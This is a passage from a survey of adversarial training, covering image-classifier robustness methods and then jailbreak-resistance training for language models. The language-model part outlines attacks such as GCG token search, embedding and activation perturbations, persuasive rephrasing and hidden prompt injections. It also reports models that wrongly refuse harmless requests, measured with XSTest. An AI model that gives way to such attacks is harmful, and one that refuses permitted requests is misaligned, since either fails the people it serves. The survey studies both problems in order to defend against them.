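If x is a picture of a cat and the standard network classifies x + δ as "dog", the TRADES terms train the robust network to predict "cat" at x + δ, while the helper term trains it to predict "dog" at x + 2δ. The decision boundary should then lie between one and two perturbation budgets from x. If the standard network still predicts "cat" at x + δ, the helper term instead extends the region that the robust network classifies as "cat". The method thus uses the standard network's predictions to determine where a wide margin is harmless.

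*HALO* (2025) reports a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robustness. On CIFAR-100, it reports 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for a TRADES baseline from another paper. HALO thus gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues got a similar rate on CIFAR-100 by lowering β from 4 to 3, with a larger network and generated images, so HALO's gain may be no more than lowering β would give. Other teams' comparisons often reuse the published numbers instead of retesting the method.

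### When the two losses pull in different directions

Training on clean and altered images together adds two gradients, and a parameter change that helps with one kind of image can hurt with the other. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this conflict with logistic regression on two MNIST digits, where the worst alteration has an exact formula. The conflict grew roughly with the square of the alteration budget.

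Their method computes the cosine of the angle between the clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a at every step. If the cosine is above a threshold such as 0.8, the method uses g_c alone. Otherwise it adds just enough of g_c to g_a to raise the cosine between the sum and g_c to the threshold.

Suppose the clean gradient g_c is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient g_a is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. The method adds 1.67 times g_c to g_a and gets (1.07, 0.8), which is at right angles to g_a. A small step against this direction therefore lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. A step against the plain average of the two gradients, (0.2, 0.4), would lower both losses. The rule favours clean accuracy and probably reduces robustness.

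Xue and colleagues instead reported a large gain in robustness that is hard to believe. Their ResNet-18 had 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The second figure is higher than the robust accuracy of the RobustBench leader, a far larger network trained on far more images. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 lowered accuracy under PGD only to 70.33%. Under a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, accuracy at 8/255 was 63.01%, eleven points lower than under ordinary PGD. All three results suggest that the attacks missed adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 comparison covers six attacks but not AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100, where the team did use AutoAttack, the gains were smaller. The method's true trade-off between robustness and accuracy is therefore unknown.

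Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tried to limit the interference by changing fewer weights. In a pretrained vision transformer, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient, so they updated only those. Setting these parameters to zero in a robust network reduced its accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the same weights also matter a great deal for ordinary classification.

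### Invariance with separate statistics

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) started from a loss that combines classification losses on the clean and altered images with a penalty on the distance between the two images' internal representations. For over 40% of the parameters, the gradient of this penalty opposed the gradient of the classification losses.

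The penalty can shrink in two ways. The network can move z′ towards z, which cleans up the altered image's representation, or move z towards z′, which corrupts the clean one. Their method, AR-AT, blocks the second way:

$$a\,L\big(f(x'), y\big) + b\,L\big(f(x), y\big) + c\,\text{Dist}\big(h(z'),\, \text{sg}(z)\big)$$

The operation sg treats z as a constant, so no gradient flows through z. The function h is a small extra network that predicts z from z′ and stabilizes training.

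AR-AT also changes batch normalisation, because clean and altered images produce different batch averages, and averages taken over a mixture of the two suit neither. During training it keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, and shares all the other weights. At test time every image goes through the layers trained on altered images, so the method doesn't need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

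An ablation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 separates the effects:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain invariance penalty | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| One-way penalty | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 |
| Both, with the predictor h | 87.23 | 49.30 |

The one-way penalty nearly eliminated the conflict between the gradients, raising their average cosine from 0.06 to 0.68, but both accuracies fell. Conflicting gradients therefore don't fully explain the lost accuracy. Separate normalisation has better support, since it raised both accuracies in every setting tested. On a wide network, it alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31%.

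The complete method, AR-AT, achieves a much better trade-off than those on the β curve. On a WideResNet-34-10, it had 90.89% clean accuracy and 50.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES, a gain of 6.6 points in clean accuracy for a loss of about one point in robust accuracy. Averaging the weights over training changed AR-AT's results to 90.06% and 54.03%, both higher than those of TRADES, although the TRADES network's weights were not averaged. Waseda and colleagues noted that the method may not carry over directly to transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation.

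### AdvProp

Separate normalisation comes from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which used adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. Its method, AdvProp, attacks each batch through a set of auxiliary normalisation layers. It then trains on the clean images through the main normalisation layers and on the altered images through the auxiliary ones. After training, the network uses only the main normalisation layers.

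AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet. It also raised accuracy by 6.5 points on images with common corruptions such as blur, and by 7.0 points on unusually difficult photographs. A larger version of the network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data.

None of these gains is in robustness to attack, and the finished network probably has very little robustness. Waseda and colleagues ran a nearly equivalent test by switching their trained ResNet-18 to its clean-image normalisation layers, with all other weights unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. AdvProp therefore doesn't escape the trade-off, because it uses altered images as extra training data and then keeps only the normalisation layers for clean images.

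With a five-step attack, each AdvProp update takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary training update. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that training for fewer epochs to compensate severely reduced accuracy, and proposed using attacks that need less computation instead.

### Images near the boundary and hard images

Other researchers suspect that adversarial training handles particular images badly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that lie very close to the decision boundary, within a tenth of the attack budget. Weakening the attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, while weakening it on the other images removed much of the robustness.

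They took this as evidence that the network's internal representation no longer matches the content of the image. There may be a simpler explanation. If a change of 0.8/255 can flip the network's prediction for an image, the prediction is unlikely to survive a change of 8/255, so attacking such images at full strength during training lowers clean accuracy and makes few of them robust. Friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after the first mistake, uses much the same effect.

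Their method, RAAT, uses the weaker attack on boundary images and adds a consistency term. Training makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, u and v, and attacks both to get u′ and v′. It then blends the attacked copies and penalises the difference between

$$f\big(\lambda u' + (1-\lambda)v'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda f(u) + (1-\lambda) f(v)$$

The term in RAAT's training objective encourages predictions to change gradually as the input changes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT improved on PGD training by 0.8 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.2 in robust accuracy. With a wide network, the gains were 0.05 and 0.8. In some cases, the gains were little larger than the variation between runs.

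Progress in this line of work is generally slow. RPAT, presented at ICCV 2025, had 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack in its team's comparison on a similar network. An earlier method, ReBAT, had 82.09% and 50.72%. When built on ReBAT's code, RAAT reached 82.76% and 51.65%.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines images that networks misclassify through much of training. An attack makes these images disproportionately harder. In logistic regression, the size of the loss gradient with respect to an example's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. If an attack lowers the score by 0.5, the gradient rises from 0.05 to 0.08 for an easy example with a score of 3. For a hard example with a score of 1, it rises from 0.27 to 0.38, almost four times the increase.

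When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of CIFAR-10 training, accuracy on the 10,000 hardest attacked training images started to rise and robust accuracy on test images started to fall. Lee and colleagues concluded that the network was memorising the hard images. Removing them from the rest of training improved test robustness.

This seems to contradict the work behind MART, a method that concentrates on misclassified images. In that work, leaving such images unattacked reduced robustness. Timing could explain the difference, because in one experiment Lee and colleagues removed the hard images only after the network had trained on them for 100 epochs.

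Because the best cut-off for removing images is hard to find, the method keeps every image and softens its label in proportion to its difficulty. With a smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, for example, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. This softening reduces the pressure on the network to memorise the labels of hard images. The method addresses robust overfitting more than the loss of clean accuracy.

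### Mixing two networks

Classifier mixing uses two networks, a standard one and a robust one, instead of requiring one network to be both accurate and robust. It averages their probabilities, with weight m on the robust network. If m is 0.6, an attack that completely fools the standard network can add at most 0.4 to the mixture's probability for a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than two thirds, because 0.6 times that margin is more than 0.4.

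Suppose the robust network misclassifies a clean picture of a horse, giving probabilities of 0.35 for horse and 0.55 for deer, while the standard network gives 0.95 and 0.03. A mixture with a weight of 0.6 on the robust network and 0.4 on the standard one gives 0.59 for horse and 0.34 for deer, so it classifies the picture correctly. However, the mixture can lose accuracy on attacked images that the robust network classifies correctly but without much confidence. If the robust network gives such an image 0.6 for the correct class and 0.3 for a wrong one, a fooled standard network can make the mixture choose the wrong class.

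Mixing therefore works best if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear function to the networks' scores before averaging them, which requires no further training. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) trains a third network to choose m for each image based on signs of an attack. An attacker can target that network too, so it is trained against a version of AutoAttack adapted to the whole system.

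MixedNUTS still lost some robustness on CIFAR-100, but it gained far more clean accuracy. It isn't directly comparable to a single network, because it requires running at least two, and the standard one can benefit from pretraining on a large dataset.

### The methods side by side

The table compares methods on a ResNet-18 with no extra images and ε = 8/255. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Each baseline comes from the same paper as the method it is compared with, except for helper-based training, whose TRADES figures come from the Robust Alignment paper.

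| Dataset | Method | Result | Baseline | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with squared error | 82.13 / 49.41 | PGD: 82.46 / 48.39 | −0.3 / +1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with squared error | 83.50 / 49.44 | TRADES: 81.47 / 49.14 | +2.0 / +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dummy classes (since broken) | 88.81 / 58.61 | PGD: 82.92 / 46.74 | +5.9 / +11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | TRADES: 81.25 / 48.54 | +6.6 / +0.5 |
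| CIFAR-10 | RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | PGD: 82.92 / 46.74 | +0.8 / +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Helper-based training | 59.19 / 23.75 | TRADES: 55.39 / 24.51 | +3.8 / −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AR-AT | 67.51 / 23.38 | TRADES: 54.74 / 23.60 | +12.8 / −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | RAAT | 58.53 / 25.65 | PGD: 56.56 / 25.02 | +2.0 / +0.6 |

The PGD training baseline, with the same architecture, had 48.39% accuracy under AutoAttack in the SCORE paper, 46.74% in the Robust Alignment paper and 42.42% in the AR-AT paper. Differences in the training schedule and in when training stopped probably explain much of this six-point spread. The spread is larger than every gain in robust accuracy in the table except the dummy-class figure, so a ranking of methods across papers means little.

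AR-AT has the largest gain in clean accuracy that has not been refuted. Its lead over LBGAT, an earlier method that trains a robust network to imitate a standard network's predictions on clean images, is smaller. In the same experiments, LBGAT had 85.00% clean accuracy and 48.85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 65.87% and 23.19% on CIFAR-100. Two teams have thus recovered several points of clean accuracy at roughly the robustness of TRADES, without new data.

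The AR-AT and RAAT figures come from the teams that invented the methods, and no outside team has yet confirmed either result with attacks designed for the method. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of dummy classes by 29 points because their classifier converts its outputs in an extra step before the final prediction. An error that large is less likely for AR-AT and RAAT, which produce ordinary classifiers without this step.

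## Adversarial training of language models and its cost in usefulness

The trade-off applies only partly to language models. In text classification, adversarial training with small perturbations does not lower clean accuracy much and sometimes raises it. Models that generate answers can be trained this way to refuse harmful requests under attack, but they usually start refusing many more harmless requests too.

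### Text classifiers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. Swapping a word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) therefore perturbed the embeddings instead of the words. Their method takes several PGD steps, computes the parameter gradient at each step and updates the model once with the average gradient, so mild perturbations count as much as strong ones.

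On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa's score rose by about 3.6 points on CoLA, which has about 8,500 training examples, but by 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit when training images were scarce.

FreeLB was designed to improve clean accuracy and gives little protection against attacks. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The attack replaced words with similar ones until the prediction changed.

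| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.32 | 8.14 |
| FreeLB | 92.20 | 9.98 |
| PGD | 89.11 | 12.96 |
| TRADES | 87.19 | 9.46 |
| TA-VAT | 91.40 | 11.93 |
| TA-VAT with learned weights | 91.51 | 18.46 |

Training with larger perturbations raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, as it does for images. With the largest perturbations, training did not converge.

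Their remedy learns how much weight to give the perturbation from each attack step. They added it to TA-VAT, which perturbs each token according to its importance. The resulting model's clean accuracy was 0.8 points below that of standard training, or seven sentences out of 872. The model therefore gained robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but the attack still fooled it on most sentences.

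### What replaces the two accuracies

A chat model has no fixed list of labels, so researchers measure its robust accuracy as the share of harmful requests it refuses under attack. They disguise each request with an attack and count the attack as successful if the model's reply helps with the request.

Two measures replace clean accuracy. One is the score on ordinary tasks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) or MT-Bench (graded conversations). The other is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a common test for such refusals, has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill time at an airport would fit this description.

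By these measures, a language model that refuses every request is perfectly robust, though it is useless. An image classifier can't score well this way, because giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label yields only 10% robust accuracy. A classifier's robust accuracy also can't exceed its clean accuracy, whereas how well a language model answers harmless requests doesn't limit how reliably it refuses harmful ones. The 2019 split of robust error into natural and boundary error therefore has no direct counterpart for language models.

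### Searching for the worst prompt

PGD can move an image slightly along the gradient and get another valid image, but a small move away from a token's embedding usually doesn't reach another token. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. One common attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. This takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

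To make training against GCG computationally feasible, Mazeika and colleagues reused attack prompts from one training step to the next. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts. At each training step, it improves eight of them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, then updates the model on the results. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

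In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings instead of text. They took ten gradient steps and limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. Each adversarial example took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. The perturbed embeddings generally match no real text, yet models that resisted them also tended to resist GCG. The correlation between the losses under the two attacks was 0.99, although the reported p-value implies that it was calculated from only four models.

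An attack can also alter the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, because they expected activations to represent more abstract features than embeddings do. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) replaces the gradient search with the simpler step of removing an internal feature associated with refusal.

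### The training objective

These methods share most of their objective. Let x be a harmful request, ŷ a harmful reply and r a refusal. The attack finds the allowed alteration δ* that makes ŷ most likely, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[U_\theta(x)\big]$$

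The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. U, which protects usefulness on ordinary requests, is either the usual loss on a helpful reply or the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's. Mazeika and colleagues found that training needs a term like U to prevent the model from refusing everything.

In TRADES, the KL divergence term adds robustness. Here it keeps answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's, so a larger λ favours usefulness over robustness.

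TRADES also applies both of its terms to the same image, while this objective applies its terms to different sets of requests. A harmless request that sounds harmful may appear in neither set, which probably explains many wrongful refusals. The defence Circuit Breakers gives some support to this explanation. Its training data included XSTest, and it was the only defence in a 2026 comparison that did not increase refusals on XSTest.

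The form of the first term matters too. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p) instead of log p, where p is the probability of the harmful reply. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, log p falls by 4.6, but −log(1 − p) falls by only 0.01. Training with log p therefore still rewards lowering p after the harmful reply has become unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off to limit this, but still found that log p gave a better trade-off than R2D2's version.

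### Early reports of a small cost

Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with R2D2. The GCG attack succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the next most robust model of the same size. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a standard Mistral chat model, so the researchers concluded that the method preserved general performance.

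Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. It refused a plain command to tell a story but complied when they asked politely, and polite wording also got it to comply with harmful requests. Researchers had missed this in the usual tests because they ran the safety tests with the chat template (the markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends) but ran MMLU, a set of exam questions, without it. The model could therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

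Their own method, CAT, combines embedding attacks with ordinary conversations. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because its loss limits how far the model moves from the original. The whole R2D2 run took about 299 times as much computation as CAPO. Training without attacks did not improve robustness. Training with one-step attacks improved it about as much as training with ten-step attacks, but reduced usefulness slightly more.

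To measure the trade-off, they trained seven small Gemma models with CAPO, varying ε and a setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. Some of the models were very robust but had no measurable usefulness. Others were slightly more useful than the original but less robust.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported a smaller loss of usefulness from latent adversarial training. They trained Llama 3 8B against combined attacks on its embeddings and activations, which reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Its compliance with harmless requests fell from 100% to 99.8%, but GPT-4 wrote those requests, and the result depends on how closely they resembled harmful ones.

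### Wrongful refusals in a shared test

*MixAT* (2025) compares these methods on the same tests and introduces another. MixAT rephrases harmful requests persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased text. About half of the training batches use rephrased requests, and the rest use the original ones.

The researchers tested 40 harmful requests with several attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. All figures are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are rescaled to a maximum of 100.

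| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100.0 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 1.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70.0 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 49.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 90.0 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5 | 58.0 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
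| Llama 3 8B | Latent (released model) | 40.0 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 100.0 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5 | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.8 |

Adversarial training lowered MMLU scores by less than three points in every case, but raised wrongful refusals by 25 to 65 points. MT-Bench scores also fell, by up to 18 points. Exam scores alone therefore leave out most of the loss in usefulness. Latent training had seemed to reduce usefulness very little when tested on GPT-4's harmless requests, but Llama 3 refused more than a third of XSTest after it.

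Better methods can improve the trade-off, as TRADES did for images. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT was far more robust than R2D2 and refused fewer harmless requests. Training on rephrased requests without perturbing embeddings kept wrongful refusals at 6%, but at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the harmful requests. There were only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points and small differences mean little.

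The MixAT team could also adjust the trade-off after training. Their method stores its changes to the model in a small set of added weights, which they multiplied by factors from 0 to 1.5. Larger factors made the model more robust and less useful. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 caused many more refusals.

Generating attacks against the current model during training also improved robustness. When the team instead generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded roughly doubled for both Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B.

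### More varied training prompts

A model can resist an elaborate attack and still answer a harmful request phrased in another language or in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attributed such failures to too little variety in the training prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that could plausibly have led to a given harmful reply. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and trained on them with embedding attacks.

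They tested the method, DAT, on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken | MMLU | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 100 | 63.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 88 | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with GCG | 77 | 61.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 36 | 63.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 100 | 78.9 | 25.2 |
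| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 93 | 78.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 75 | 77.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18 | 77.3 | 53.6 |

On Llama 3, DAT was much more robust than CAT and refused the same number of harmless requests. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. More data improved robustness without further loss of usefulness, much as extra images did for classifiers. DAT still raised the rate of wrongful refusals by about 20 percentage points compared with the original model.

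The test favours DAT because the strongest attack generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. Among the other four attacks on Llama 3, the highest success rate was 13% against CAT and 8% against DAT.

The same diffusion attack shows that measured robustness can depend heavily on which attacks are used. In *MixAT*'s own tests, attacks succeeded on only 15% of harmful requests to the version of Llama 3 trained with added GCG prompts. When Hu and colleagues tested that method, four attacks each succeeded on at most 4% of requests, but the diffusion attack succeeded on 77%. Researchers had also overestimated the robustness of image defences because they tested them with weak attacks.

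### No agreed budget and no single right answer

Image researchers can compare methods at a budget ε of 8/255, but language model researchers have no standard budget. Xhonneux and colleagues limited ε to a small fraction of an embedding's length. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity and limited only the number of attack steps. When an attack rewrites a request, there is no obvious way to measure its distance from the original, so researchers can't plot usefulness against a shared ε.

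The grading is uncertain too. The unmodified Llama 3 8B refused 2% of XSTest prompts in *MixAT* and 34% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so only comparisons within one paper are safe. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed.

Some requests also have no single correct answer. For example, a request for encryption code may come from a developer who wants to protect files or a criminal who wants to write ransomware. Mazeika and colleagues removed such requests from HarmBench, which makes scoring easier but leaves out cases where the trade-off is hardest to avoid.

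In *CHASE* (2026), researchers trained one model to write attacks and another to resist them. The defender complied with more than 60% of XSTest's factual requests but refused over 70% of requests involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. The researchers interpreted this as a rule learned from the attacks, which often use fiction, and argued that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worthwhile. A user with a harmless question would still consider the refusal a mistake.

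*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats over-refusal as a problem of resolving ambiguity. The model learns to reason through unsafe readings of a request without letting them decide the final answer. OpenAI introduced a related approach, safe-completions, with GPT-5. It trains the model to help as much as it safely can instead of only choosing whether to refuse.

### Comparisons across models and developers' reports

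*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured wrongful refusals and harmful compliance in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, wrongly refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, so frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety. But the models differed in many ways besides how readily they refuse, so the near-zero correlation doesn't contradict the trade-off that appears when researchers change one setting on the same model. A sample of 21 models could also be too small to detect a moderate correlation.

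*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's results from adversarial training of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. Google trained the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email, and complete the user's original task. This is closer to image classification than refusal training is, because the right response stays the same when an attacker interferes.

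Across six combinations of attack and task, the average attack success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5, although one attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The team found no unacceptable loss of ordinary ability and cited the model's high score on a public leaderboard. They did not report results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, so any loss of ability could be small or could be hidden by other improvements.

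Developers' reports from 2026 are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much more robust to attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at both handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk, which reduces the loss of usefulness for other users.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models. However, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

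Some of the loss in usefulness can also come from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block dangerous uses of Claude Fable 5.1, and deliberately set them to block some harmless requests while it works on their accuracy. These classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. These reports show that newer models can improve in both robustness and usefulness, but none separates the effect of adversarial training from other changes, so they don't show how much usefulness a model of fixed ability loses by becoming more robust.
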